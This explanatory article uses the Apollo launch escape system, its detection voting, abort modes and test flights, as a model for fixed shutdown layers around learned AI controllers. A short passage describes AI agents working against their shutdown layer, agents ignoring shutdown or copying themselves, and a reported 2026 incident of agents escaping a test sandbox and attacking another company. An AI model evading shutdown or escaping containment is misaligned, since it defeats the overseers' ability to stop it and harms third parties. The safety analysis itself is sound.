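# The Apollo launch escape system as a model for non-learned shutdown layers around AI systems

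## What an escape rocket is and why it is compared with an AI shutdown layer

The Apollo launch escape system was a small rocket that sat on top of a much larger one. If the large rocket failed during launch, the small one would pull the astronauts' capsule clear and carry it high enough for its parachutes to open. NASA and its contractors designed and qualified the system's three solid-fuel motors between 1961 and 1966, according to the *Apollo experience report* on them. No Apollo crew had to use the escape system. Engineers now build safeguards with a similar purpose for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These are separate devices or programs that follow fixed rules and can stop or override the AI when it goes wrong.

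The Saturn V was the large rocket, or booster, used for the flights to the Moon. It had three stacked stages, each with its own engines and tanks, and each fell away once it had finished firing. The crew of three sat near the top in the command module, a cone-shaped capsule and the only part of the stack that returned to Earth.

A failing booster leaves only seconds to act. According to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2021), the escape system was mainly for explosions on or near the launch pad, first-stage engines swinging hard over to one side, and engine failure in roughly the first 30 seconds of flight. The tanks hold fuel and liquid oxygen, which explode if they mix and ignite. An engine that swings hard over can turn the vehicle broadside to the oncoming air, which breaks it up. A booster that loses power just after liftoff may fall back onto the pad.

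According to NASA, the escape tower and its motors stood 33 feet tall and weighed about 8,000 pounds. The main motor burned for 3.2 seconds, enough to carry the 13,000-pound capsule about a mile from the booster. Automatic circuits could start an abort (giving up the mission to reach a safe state) during the first 100 seconds of flight, and the crew could start one by hand until they discarded the tower, shortly after the second stage lit.

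The designers kept this equipment as separate from the booster as they could. They followed a rule, described in another NASA account of Apollo, of minimizing the connections between complex pieces of hardware. Only about 100 wires joined the Saturn to the spacecraft, and most of them were for emergency detection. Relays in the booster could fire the escape motor, but the electricity came from the spacecraft, so a loss of power in the booster would not cut power to the motor.

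### The four parts of an abort layer

The four parts of an abort layer are sensing, decision, action and a safe state. Sensors or people detect that something is wrong, and a circuit, a program or a person decides whether it is bad enough to act on. Equipment then puts the system into a state where it can be left without causing the harm the layer was meant to prevent. On Apollo, instruments in the booster did most of the sensing, and fixed circuits or the spacecraft's commander made the decision. Motors carried out the action, and the safe state was a capsule floating in the sea.

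Each part depends on the ones before it. If each of the four parts works 99 times in 100 when the earlier ones have worked, the whole layer works with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96 times in 100. A better motor helps little if the sensors miss one emergency in five, because the layer still fails in those emergencies.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, uses an everyday abort layer, the red stop button beside an escalator, to show how such layers fail. Early on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. This was a *missed abort*, a real emergency in which the safety layer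 acts too late or not at all. A *false abort* is an activation when there is no emergency. A prankster can cause one by pressing the button, and the sudden stop can injure people standing on the steps.

*Warning time* is the time between the start of an abort and the harm it must escape. On the escalator, it starts when somebody presses the button, and the steps must stop before the clothing causes harm. The twenty minutes at Davis station were a delay in deciding to press the button, so they don't count as warning time. An early press would have gained that time.

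*Coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the layer can detect and handle. An escalator stop button that only cuts the motor's power covers trapped clothing but not a broken drive chain, because a loaded escalator with a broken chain can run backwards with the motor off. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. If the stop buttons at both ends of an escalator use the same cable, one break in it disables them both.

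A more sensitive trigger misses fewer emergencies but causes more false aborts, and when emergencies are rare, false aborts can be a surprisingly large share of the total. If a hypothetical booster got into serious trouble on one launch in 100, and its abort layer caught every such case but also fired by mistake on one sound launch in 100, then 10,000 launches would produce 100 justified aborts and 99 false ones. On Apollo, a false abort would have ended a lunar mission and put the crew through a violent ride. That was much better than losing the crew, but bad enough that the designers could not simply make the trigger as sensitive as possible.

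### Why engineers want a fixed layer around a learned controller

A controller turns measurements into commands. In a conventional controller, engineers write the rule themselves, such as how far to swing a rocket's engines when its nose drifts by a given amount. A *learned controller* gets its behaviour from training on data. In July 2023, US Air Force testers flew a large drone, the XQ-58A, with neural networks in control. According to Bowers and Thomas (2024), the networks took in the state of the aircraft and its surroundings and produced commands for the throttle, the rate of roll and how hard to pull up. The networks had learned in a simulator by deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Bowers and Thomas raise two safety concerns, that such networks can be difficult to explain and that these had to move from simulation to a real aircraft.

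Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a network is safe when failures must be very rare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites the standard for commercial aviation, under which the worst failures must be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours. If an aircraft fails at exactly that rate, the chance that it flies *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*T*/10⁹). This falls to 5 percent when *T* is about three billion hours, so testers who wanted 95 percent confidence would need that many hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than three centuries to complete them.

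Conventional flight software cannot pass such a test either. Its engineers rely on understanding the design well enough to argue from its structure, which they cannot do with a neural network. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that critical components require near-complete understanding of their behaviour, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. Mathematical proof is the other route, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) finds that it scales poorly to large models and that engineers often lack a precise statement of correct behaviour to prove. The paper also warns against relying on benchmark scores, because a model can do well on its own while the vehicle around it fails dangerously in conditions unlike those the model was trained in.

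This is why many engineers put something simpler between the network and the machinery. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) compares such a filter to a driving instructor who can overrule the student. Knowing when to brake is easier than driving well, and a safety filter is likewise generally easier to find than the best possible controller. This approach, called *runtime assurance*, monitors a controller in operation and switches to a trusted action before the system breaks a safety limit. It is now a common architecture for learned controllers, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) turns the idea into a general recommendation to aim for "safe use of AI" before "safe AI".

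The word "before" matters in that definition because a system can be beyond saving before it breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall, moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no limit, but no brake can stop it in time. The layer has to act while the car is still in the *recoverable set*, the states from which the trusted backup can keep the system safe.

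The arrangement is attractive because engineers can verify the layer without understanding the network, and they do not have to repeat the verification when they retrain or enlarge the network. Hobbs and colleagues note that the layer also adds components that can fail, evidence to gather for certification, and places for an intruder to attack. They advise against adding a layer where a simple controller can do the whole job.

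Sensing causes a deeper difficulty, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect other cars, which in practice takes machine learning. The guard then has a learned component of its own, and the same fog may keep both the guard and the controller it monitors from detecting a car. That would be a common-cause failure, and the design depends on the two failing independently. The case for fixed layers seems strongest where simple instruments can detect the danger, as they could for many booster failures.

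### Stopping and handing over

Some machines are safe once they stop. A train usually is, so its abort layer needs only brakes. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so its abort layer has to hand control to something that keeps it flying. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of controller that can do this. A *recovery controller* takes over in an emergency and gives control back as soon as possible, like the system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft out of a dive toward the ground. A *reversionary controller* takes over permanently and completes the remaining tasks, perhaps less well than the original would have.

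Firing Apollo's escape system would have ended the mission, and the booster's guidance would not have regained control of the capsule. This makes it a latched intervention. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) distinguishes latched interventions from unlatched ones, in which control can pass back and forth between the main controller and the safety layer.

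Even so, stopping was complicated. NASA's sequence for an abort from the pad has 21 steps, from the signal to cut off the booster engines to the release of the main parachutes after splashdown. Other systems are just as hard to stop. Perez points out that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the very release its operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut it down in sequence.

For AI software, it is often unclear whether a shutdown or a handoff is wanted, or what a shutdown would consist of. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats shutdown and handoff as a research problem, and raises the question of what it means to shut down a system that has already sent a copy of its code to another one. It also describes how, if most AI agents in a group obey a shutdown command, the few that don't may do harm by carrying on as usual, much as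 a routine takeoff would become dangerous if air traffic controllers around the world were on strike.

### The comparison and its weak points

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between escape rockets and AI shutdown, though some authors come close. Perez compares AI with escalators, process plants and railways. O'Connor (2023), a former Air Force flight test engineer, draws lessons for AI safety from the history of flight testing. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* discusses a rocket, but as an example of a decision made too late. The rocket's managers left it outdoors while a hurricane formed because moving it would have delayed the schedule, and by the time they were sure of the storm, they could no longer move it.

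NASA built Apollo's abort layer separately from the machine it guarded, gave it fixed rules, and tested it in flight. If that produced a dependable layer, similar methods might produce one around a learned controller. But Saturn's guidance was not learned; engineers wrote it and could read it. Apollo is therefore evidence about separate abort layers in general, but it includes no case of one guarding a neural network.

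How much this matters depends on the part of the layer. If engineers can build the shutdown action without reference to the controller's inner workings, as Hobbs and colleagues maintain, then it would work as reliably on a learned controller as on a conventional one. This matters more for coverage, meaning the range of failures the layer can detect. Apollo's engineers could list the ways a booster fails, and many of those failures showed up as lost thrust or excessive turning, but a learned controller can make a bad decision while every instrument reads normal.

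The two layers also have different jobs. The escape system carried the crew away from the hazard and did not need to stop it. In an abort during the first 30 seconds of a Saturn V flight, it deliberately left the booster's engines running, under rules that protected the launch range. An AI system usually has no capsule to pull clear, because the people at risk are not on board. In this respect AI shutdown looks more like flight termination, the other separate safety layer on rockets, which ends the flight of a stray vehicle to protect the public. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes versions that make this decision on board, using live data and pre-written logic. Commercial "kill switches" for AI agents work similarly. One product in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026)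 lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue.

An AI agent may be able to work against its shutdown layer, whereas a booster cannot work against its escape tower. Perez treats this as what separates agents from every earlier machine, and cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment during an internal test and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Apollo record has nothing comparable, so it is likely to be more useful for shutdown layers around drones and cars than for those around agents that can find out how the layer works.

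## How the Apollo escape system detected failure and acted

The commander could start an Apollo abort by hand, or relays in the booster could start one, and the same automatic sequence followed. IBM's *Apollo-Saturn Emergency Detection System Description* (1966), the technical manual for the Saturn V's detection equipment, treats detecting a failure and carrying out an abort as separate jobs. The *emergency detection system*, which consisted of sensors, voting circuits and displays, either started an abort or warned the crew that they might need one. Sequencers and motors then carried out the abort. Only the escape system used these motors, but most of the sensors also served the booster in normal flight, so some faults could affect both the booster and its safety layer.

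### The tower, its motors and its cover

The tower was a ten-foot lattice of titanium tubes on the nose of the capsule. Three solid-fuel motors sat above it, topped by a nose cone filled with instruments. The figures in the table come from NASA's *Launch escape subsystem*.

| Motor | Thrust | Burn time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch escape | 147,000 pounds | 3.2 seconds | Pull the capsule off the booster |
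| Pitch control | 2,400 pounds | 0.5 seconds | Tip the flight path toward the Atlantic in a low abort |
| Tower jettison | 31,500 pounds | About 1 second | Remove the tower after an abort or during a normal launch |

The launch escape motor's thrust was about seven times the combined weight of the tower and the capsule. The capsule had to move sideways as well as up, because otherwise it might have come down on the burning booster. One of the motor's four outward-pointing nozzles therefore had a slightly wider throat than the nozzle opposite, which tilted the thrust by about 2.75 degrees. The pitch control motor weighed 50 pounds, against 4,700 for the escape motor, but it could tip the assembly over because it pushed sideways near the top of a long stack.

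The jettison motor had to work on every flight, because the tower had to come off before the parachutes could open. The tower therefore added a way for an otherwise normal mission to fail. If the jettison motor did not light, the crew could use the escape motor to pull the tower away. NASA's engineers also limited the risk by starting from a rule that the motors should use existing technology and designs as far as possible. The *Apollo experience report* on the motors credits that rule for the small number of problems in their development.

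A 700-pound cover of fiberglass and cork enclosed the capsule and shielded it from the escape motor's exhaust and the heat of the climb through the atmosphere. The cover was attached to the tower and came off with it.

Two metal surfaces about four feet long, called *canards*, lay flush with the skin near the top of the tower until an abort. Eleven seconds after the abort signal, small cartridges fired, and their gas drove a piston that opened the canards and locked them in place. The air pushing on them swung the capsule around so that its blunt end faced forward and its parachutes faced back.

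### From the signal to the parachutes

According to the *Apollo Operations Handbook* (1969), the commander aborted from the launch pad by turning a hand controller on his couch counterclockwise. Two boxes of relays and timers in the capsule then automatically sent a cutoff signal to the booster and restarted the commander's clock. Next, they stopped the current in the cable to the service module, the cylinder below the capsule that held the spacecraft's main engine. They also pressurized the capsule's own small thrusters and switched its electrical load to its own batteries.

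Explosive charges cut the ties to the service module, and a guillotine cut the cable. The escape and pitch control motors lit only after both were cut. As the capsule climbed, it began to dump the propellant for its thrusters. The canards opened at 11 seconds. About three seconds later, at about 4,000 feet, explosive nuts released the tower's legs and the jettison motor pulled the tower away.

The landing sequence began four-tenths of a second after the tower separated. The capsule shed the heat shield over its parachutes, and a small parachute dragged the shield clear. Drogue parachutes steadied the capsule and then detached, and pilot parachutes pulled out the main ones. After splashdown, the main parachutes detached so they could not drag the capsule through the water.

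Two features of the wiring kept this sequence from stalling. First, the capsule proceeded with its escape even if the booster's engines did not respond to the cutoff signal. Second, a circuit through the tower selected the means of escape. If the tower was still attached and the crew's jettison switch was in its launch position, the sequencers fired the escape motor. Once the tower was gone, they used the service module's engine.

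### How the escape changed with altitude

NASA divided launch aborts into four modes and split the first by altitude. The table combines NASA's description of the hardware with the *Apollo experience report* on abort planning, by Hyle, Foggatt and Weber.

| Mode | When it applied | How the crew got away |
|---|---|---|
| IA | From the pad to 42 seconds after liftoff | Escape and pitch control motors, then canards |
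| IB | From 42 seconds to 100,000 feet | Escape motor, then canards |
| IC | From 100,000 feet to tower jettison | Escape motor, with the capsule's thrusters to turn it |
| II | After tower jettison | Separation from the booster and a landing in the Atlantic |
| III | Later, at higher speed | A timed braking burn to control the landing point |
| IV | About the last two minutes of the launch | A burn of the spacecraft's engine to reach orbit |

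When an abort began high up, the sequencers kept the tower attached until the capsule had fallen to about 24,000 feet. In the highest tower aborts, the air was too thin for the canards to be much use. Under the procedure in IBM's manual, the crew would discard the tower before the canards opened, then use the capsule's thrusters to turn it.

On a normal Saturn V launch, the crew jettisoned the tower at about 295,000 feet, some 30 seconds after the second stage lit. They timed this using the clock and a light that showed the stages had separated. They normally pressed two switches, although either was enough, and the explosive nut on each tower leg had two detonators. At this height the air was so thin that a vehicle out of control was much less likely to break up and explode, so the crew no longer needed such a violent means of escape.

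The safe state also changed, from a capsule floating in the sea early in the flight to a stable orbit in mode IV, from which the crew could choose where to land. Hyle, Foggatt and Weber did not consider mode IV strictly an abort, because it did not bring the crew straight home and might leave enough propellant for part of the mission.

### The automatic triggers

The detection system could start an abort by itself only if two of the five first-stage engines lost thrust or the vehicle turned too fast in pitch (nose up or down), yaw (nose left or right) or roll (about its long axis). IBM reserved automatic aborts for emergencies that would quickly break up the vehicle, and left the rest to the crew.

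Each first-stage engine had three pressure switches that stayed closed while the engine produced at least 89 percent of its rated thrust. When at least two of the three opened, the circuits treated the engine as failed and lit a warning light in the capsule. A NASA list of abort limits gives "continue" as the response to a single engine failure. The loss of a second engine started the abort.

The limits on turning varied by vehicle. AS-501 and AS-502 were the uncrewed flights Apollo 4 and Apollo 6, and AS-503 was Apollo 8, the first crewed flight of the Saturn V.

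| Saturn V vehicle | Pitch and yaw limit | Roll limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original design in the manual | 3 degrees per second, rising to 5 after about 20 seconds | 20 degrees per second |
| AS-501 and AS-502 | 5 degrees per second throughout | 20 degrees per second |
| AS-503 to AS-508 | 4 degrees per second, then 9.2 | 20 degrees per second |

Engineers had to set the abort limits high enough that a gust of wind would not end a sound flight, but low enough to leave the crew time to escape. Boeing's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Emergency Detection System Analysis* describes how they chose the limits for one vehicle, AS-504. They studied how the rocket would move and whether its structure would hold after various malfunctions and in various winds. They used the results to define the sensors and limits, and then assessed how safe the crew would be. The quality of the limits therefore depended on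 which malfunctions the engineers had studied.

From AS-503 onward, the relays that raised the rate limit to 9.2 degrees per second late in the first-stage burn also switched off the automatic rate abort. The higher limit therefore seems to have controlled the crew's warning light, and a person decided how to respond.

NASA's list includes one more automatic trigger, a breakup of the vehicle between the capsule and the instrument unit, the ring of booster electronics above the third stage. IBM's manual does not list this as a separate trigger, perhaps because of the wiring. In normal flight the booster kept current flowing to a set of relays in the capsule, and it signalled an abort by cutting that current. A breakup that tore the wires apart would also have cut the current, and so led toward an abort. If the circuit had instead needed a new signal from the booster to start an abort, the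 torn wires would have blocked it.

### When the designers held the layer back

The designers blocked engine cutoff for the first 30 seconds of a Saturn V flight, and the first 40 seconds on the smaller Saturn IB, to keep the booster from falling back on the launch area. A crew that aborted in that period would have had to pull away from a booster that was still thrusting.

If only a timer had blocked engine cutoff, an abort at ten seconds would have left the cutoff command waiting in the circuits, and the engines would have stopped as soon as the timer ran out. IBM's manual describes extra relays that prevented this. They left the decision to stop the engines after an early abort to the range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting the public from a stray rocket.

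The designers ended automatic abort before the first stage finished because engines lose thrust when they shut down on schedule, just as they do when they fail, so an armed system would have triggered an abort during a normal shutdown. NASA's account of the hardware gives the switch-off time as 100 seconds after liftoff, while the list of abort limits gives it as two minutes. The crew turned off three switches, and as a backup, the instrument unit automatically disarmed the two triggers just before the center engine stopped.

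For the rest of the climb, a person had to start any abort. Part of the justification comes from Hyle, Foggatt and Weber, who argue that once the vehicle has left the thicker part of the atmosphere, a malfunction is much less likely to break it up and the crew have longer to act.

The crew could also disable the automatic system before its circuits produced an abort signal. One switch turned off the whole system, and two others turned off the engine trigger and the rate trigger separately. These switches let the crew stop a faulty sensor from ending a good flight, but a wrong setting could cause a missed abort.

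Arming the automatic system normally required an enabling signal from the ground before launch, a liftoff signal, and a switch in the capsule. A pushbutton could replace the ground signal and the liftoff signal if either failed to arrive. The button was labeled "manual abort enable", and IBM warned that this might mislead because the button had nothing to do with manual aborts. The commander's hand controller needed no arming signals.

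### The single-failure rule and two-out-of-three voting

The designers' main principle for all of the detection circuits was that no single failure inside them may cause or prevent an abort. Each half of this rule is easy to meet alone. If either of two sensors can start an abort, the system is protected against a dead sensor, but the chances of a false alarm double. Requiring both sensors to agree protects against a false alarm, but lets either one block a real abort.

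Three sensors with a majority vote guard against both missed emergencies and false alarms. Suppose that each channel (a sensor and its wiring) has a 0.01 chance of failing to signal in an emergency and a 0.01 chance of signalling when there is none, and that the channels fail independently. The arrangements then compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Chance of a missed abort | Chance of a false abort |
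|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two channels, either can start an abort | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The last row is the chance that exactly two channels fail plus the chance that all three do. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails, the total is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With *p* = 0.01, this is 0.000297 + 0.000001, or about 0.0003. Voting makes both kinds of error more than thirty times rarer than with one channel.

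The Saturn V had three gyroscopes for each axis of rotation and fifteen thrust switches on its first stage, with a separate vote for each axis and each engine. When a trigger condition was met, six relays in the booster passed the signal to the capsule. IBM's engineers connected them so that even two simultaneous relay failures could neither start nor prevent an abort. In the capsule, two out of three further relays had to agree.

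Engineers also tripled the relays that switched off automatic abort, because a relay stuck in the "off" position would have disabled automatic abort, just as a dead sensor would. They used two circuits instead of three for the abort sequence itself and for the crew's warning lights.

A voting circuit with one dead channel still works, so nobody may notice the fault, even though a second failure would disable the circuit. Before launch, technicians therefore simulated emergencies in the vehicle and watched how the detection circuits responded. Their control panel had separate lights for the three rate switches on each axis and the three thrust switches on each engine, so they could find a single dead channel.

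### How independent the parts were

The figure of 0.0003 assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.0005 chance of a shared fault that disables all three together, such as a bad connector or a mistake in setting their limits. That one fault is more likely than all the combinations of separate failures, and it raises the total chance of a missed abort to about 0.0008. Making each channel ten times more reliable would cut the 0.0003 to 0.000003, but the total would still be slightly above 0.0005. Past this point, better sensors help very little, and engineers have to look for what the channels share.

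Apollo's designers took the most care with electrical power. Each Saturn stage ran its part of the detection system from its own batteries, and the spacecraft ran its part from three separate batteries. When one stage needed information from another, it sent its own current to a relay that the other stage controlled. If the relay was closed, the current came back. This let the stages exchange information without connecting their power supplies, so stray currents between them could not produce false signals.

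This way of supplying power took extra wires, and so did the duplicate circuits. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, the spacecraft manager George Low gives these as the two reasons the booster and the spacecraft needed as many as 100 or so connecting wires. He valued a small connection because one person could understand all of it and work out what a change on either side would do. He guessed that ten times as many wires might have taken a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. Many design mistakes are shared faults, because the same wrong assumption goes into every copy of a circuit, and they are easier to find in a connection that one person can check.

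The sensors were much less separate. IBM's manual lists only five components designed mainly for emergency detection: the escape system, the sensor in its nose, two timers, and the box that held the voting relays. Most of the rest belonged to other systems. The relays that reported a failed first-stage engine also helped shut that engine down. The gyroscopes in the Control-EDS Rate Gyro Package measured how fast the vehicle was turning for both flight control and emergency detection.

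Sharing the gyroscopes saved weight and parts, but it weakened the layer against one kind of emergency. If a fault in the package made all three pitch gyroscopes read zero, the flight control system would lose a measurement it needed to keep the rocket steady. The detection circuits would receive the same zeros, so they would not detect the rocket starting to swing.

A fault of this kind is more dangerous than would be expected from the voting calculation. Suppose the hypothetical booster gets into serious trouble on one launch in 100, and a shared fault has a 0.0005 chance of occurring on each launch. If the fault is unrelated to the trouble, the two coincide on about five launches in a million. If the fault causes the trouble, the automatic abort fails whenever the fault occurs, which is on five launches in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The crew had other instruments that might have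 saved them, including the spacecraft's own guidance system, which measured attitude and turning rate separately from the booster.

Every detection signal also passed through the voting box, which was the only communications link between the Saturn and the spacecraft. The box's three channels had separate relays but shared a housing, so a fire or a heavy blow could have affected all three.

Ground tests of the jettison motor produced a small common-cause failure. Each igniter had two bridgewires, thin wires that heat up and set off the charge, in case one failed. NASA's *Apollo Tower Jettison Motor Qualification Issue* describes two motors that lit too slowly because technicians had used a firing harness improperly. The mistake cut the current to both bridgewires, from 5 amperes each to about 2.5, so the second wire gave no protection.

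The fault lay in the test equipment, so NASA left those two results out of its assessment of the motor. It never established the cause of a third slow ignition but left that result out too, partly because the test deliberately simulated two other failures at once and the motor did not have to pass under those conditions. Engineers widened the igniter's flame ports and thinned a layer of tape in case either was the cause, and the modified igniters then passed a separate series of tests without a failure.

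### What the circuits, the crew and the ground each decided

The *Apollo experience report* on abort planning sorts launch failures by how they develop and assigns each kind to whoever was best placed to judge it. The automatic circuits and the crew handled fast failures, such as an engine swinging hard over to one side, because only they could act soon enough. Planners simulated the most probable fast failures to set the limits for both the circuits and the crew.

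Catching slow deviations was mainly the job of controllers on the ground. A guidance error might bend the rocket's path so gradually that nothing in the capsule seemed wrong, while a plot of speed against climb angle in the control room showed it drifting off course. The controllers had to call for an abort while the crew could still survive one. They worked to limits that left the crew 100 seconds to carry out the abort and kept deceleration on re-entry below 16 g, or sixteen times the force of gravity. The crew had similar information in charts that NASA (1969) issued for Apollo 10, which marked structural, heating and re-entry limits against the planned climb.

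Flight controllers on the ground also took the lead when an upper stage shut down early or late. The vehicle was often in no immediate danger, but they had to work out whether it would reach orbit and, if not, which abort mode would land the crew in a suitable place. Ground tracking was better for this than anything on board. On a crewed flight, though, they could only request an abort by lighting a red lamp in the capsule. The commander then decided whether to start the abort by turning his hand controller. The same lamp came on if the range safety officer armed the charges that would destroy the booster.

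Some failures did not require an abort. If the booster lost its attitude reference (the equipment that tracked which way it was pointing), the crew could connect the spacecraft's guidance system to the booster's controls and continue toward orbit. This handover to a backup controller could save the mission as well as the crew.

For a manual abort, IBM's manual required at least two separate signs of trouble that did not come from the same sensor. A light in the capsule showing that an engine had failed and a radio report of the failure from the ground counted as only one sign, because the telemetry came from the same circuit as the light, and one broken switch could produce both. A light together with a drop in acceleration that the crew could feel counted as two. If the onboard instruments disagreed with data relayed from the ground, the crew were to believe the instruments.

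The rule served the same purpose for the crew as voting did for the circuits, but it drew on more varied evidence. Three identical gyroscopes can share a design flaw, while an engine switch and a person's sense of being pushed into a couch have almost nothing in common. The nose-cone sensor added another kind of evidence by measuring the difference in air pressure between opposite sides of the nose, which depends on the angle at which the rocket meets the air and on the dynamic pressure. A rising reading could reveal a slow control failure before the rocket was turning fast enough to light the rate warning. On NASA's list, however, the reading is grounds for an abort only after an attitude error or, later than 50 seconds into the flight, the failure of an engine used for steering.

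Between 50 seconds and two minutes into the flight, when air loads were severe, NASA's list included an immediate manual abort if the guidance-failure and excessive-rate lights were both on. But IBM's changes for AS-503 and later vehicles made a loss of the attitude reference turn on both lights while the automatic rate abort was armed. A single false signal from the booster's guidance equipment could therefore have lit both, and a commander following the list would have aborted because of that one signal, even though the list required two lights. For other times in the flight, the list paired the guidance light with the spacecraft's own attitude display, the turning rates or confirmation from the ground.

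## What happened in the six Apollo escape tests

Between November 1963 and January 1966, NASA flew the escape system six times over the New Mexico desert without crew. The flights tested how well the motors, canards and parachutes carried out an abort, but barely tested the circuits that controlled whether an abort started.

Five of the six tests used *boilerplates*, test capsules that NASA built to match the production capsule in size, shape, mass and center of gravity. They carried recording instruments instead of most of the working systems. In two tests the escape motor lifted the capsule straight off the ground. In the other four, a small booster called the Little Joe II first carried it to the speed and altitude the engineers had chosen for the abort.

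The Little Joe II could hold up to seven large solid-fuel motors, called Algols, and six small ones, called Recruits, so engineers could tailor each flight by choosing which motors to install and when to light them. According to Drew Ex Machina's *A Successful Failure* (2021), a history of the third of these flights, NASA launched from White Sands Missile Range because Cape Kennedy was busy and because recovering a capsule on land was easier and cheaper than at sea.

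Two of the flights were meant to reach high *dynamic pressure*, the pressure of the oncoming air on a moving vehicle. It equals ½*ρv*², where *ρ* is the density of the air and *v* is the vehicle's speed. During a launch, it rises as the rocket gathers speed and then falls as the air thins. The target for the first of these flights was 600 pounds per square foot. Over the capsule's 129-square-foot base, that pressure would produce a force of about 78,000 pounds, more than half the thrust of the escape motor. The true drag depends on the capsule's shape, but a force of roughly that size holds the capsule back while a booster may still be pushing up from behind.

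### The booster's own test flight

The Little Joe II flew once with a dummy escape system, on August 28, 1963, before it carried a working one. The booster reached the speed and dynamic pressure that the first escape test would need. Ground controllers then sent a command to end the Algol motor's thrust by cutting open its case, but the cutting charges never went off. The vehicle hit the desert about nine miles north of the pad.

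To carry out the command, a radio receiver had to close a relay, which fired a small explosive block. The block then had to set off a detonating cord, and the cord had to set off a charge shaped to cut through the motor case. General Dynamics' *Launch Vehicle Flight Report* (1963) traces the failure to the cord. The tube that carried it did not line up with the explosive block and ended only about three inches away, so technicians had to strip back the cord's protective layers and bend it into an S to make it fit. The bending separated the grains of explosive inside, and the detonation died out.

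Engineers tested this explanation by copying the installation on a mock-up in a sandbagged bunker, and the cord failed again. In a second test, they stripped the cord the same way but did not bend it at the block, and it exploded along its whole length. Calling the cord "wrongly installed" is therefore a little unfair to the technicians, because the layout left them no good way to install it.

The booster had two destruct receivers, and both received the command. The duplication did not help, apparently because both cords had to make the same awkward bend, which made this a common-cause failure. Technicians had tested the destruct system during the countdown, finishing more than four hours before launch. Such a check can cover receivers and relays, but it cannot include firing the explosives, so they were first fully tested in flight.

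General Dynamics recorded this as the only objective the flight missed. The miss mattered because the first escape test on a Little Joe II was going to use the same kind of ground command to end the booster's thrust.

### Pad Abort Test 1 and A-001

The first escape test, on November 7, 1963, used no booster. Engineers stood a production escape system and a boilerplate capsule on three supports on a concrete pad, then sent an abort signal from the ground to a relay in the escape system's sequencer, which lit the escape and pitch control motors at almost the same time. According to NASA's summary report on the Apollo program, which describes all six tests, the tower separated about 15 seconds later. The capsule came down under its parachutes at 24 feet per second, or about 16 miles per hour, and landed 165.1 seconds into the test.

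The boilerplate capsule cleared the minimum altitude for a pad abort by 970 feet and the minimum range by 1,525 feet. The assembly was less stable than engineers had predicted while the motors were firing, but the flight met all its objectives. Because the boilerplate's structure was unlike the real capsule's, it carried no instruments to measure structural loads. The test therefore showed where the motors would take a crew, but not how the real structure would withstand the flight. The escape system also did not yet have canards or a protective cover.

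A-001, flown on May 13, 1964, after a day's delay for wind, tested an escape at high dynamic pressure, near the speed of sound. One Algol and six Recruit motors lifted the boilerplate. A single ground command then ruptured the Algol's casing, lit the escape and pitch control motors, and separated the capsule from the dummy service module below it. The charge used to rupture the casing had failed the previous August but worked this time.

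Two things went wrong. The booster touched the capsule again as its thrust ended, damaging the heat shield on the capsule's base. Later, one of the three main parachutes tore away because its riser, the strap that held it to the capsule, had rubbed against a structure on the upper deck. Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a chronology of the program, identifies the structure as a dummy of one of the capsule's small thrusters. The real capsule would carry a thruster there, so the same fault could have occurred in service.

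The parachutes had enough margin for one to fail. The capsule came down on the remaining two at 26 to 30 feet per second. The slower speed was presumably at the ground, where the air is thickest. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a landing at 26 feet per second has about 17 percent more energy than one at the planned 24.

NASA counted the parachute as the flight's only missed objective. The contact with the booster did not count against any objective, although it may have been more worrying for a crew, because an escape system has to get clear of the booster and on this flight the booster briefly caught up with the capsule. Engineers write a test's objectives before they know what will go wrong, so the list can leave out problems that the test uncovers.

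### A-002 and the wrong weather constant

The next flight, on December 8, 1964, was to test an abort at the maximum dynamic pressure of a Saturn launch, close to the limits at which the Saturn's emergency detection system would signal an abort. It was the first flight with canards, a protective cover over the capsule, and two drogue parachutes instead of one. Its Little Joe II was also steerable.

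An out-of-control booster rarely points straight ahead when the crew has to leave it, so engineers wanted the Little Joe II to pitch its nose up just before the abort. According to NASA's *Apollo Spacecraft to Test Escape System in White Sands Test* (1964), a press kit issued two days before the flight, a radio command was to start the pitch-up 35.5 seconds after liftoff. A timer in the booster was to start the abort about two seconds later, about 31,000 feet above the range.

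The ground team timed the pitch-up command by watching a live plot of dynamic pressure against Mach number, the ratio of the vehicle's speed to the speed of sound. The plot depended on weather data, and someone had entered a wrong constant, so the pitch-up came 2.4 seconds early and the flight missed its planned test point.

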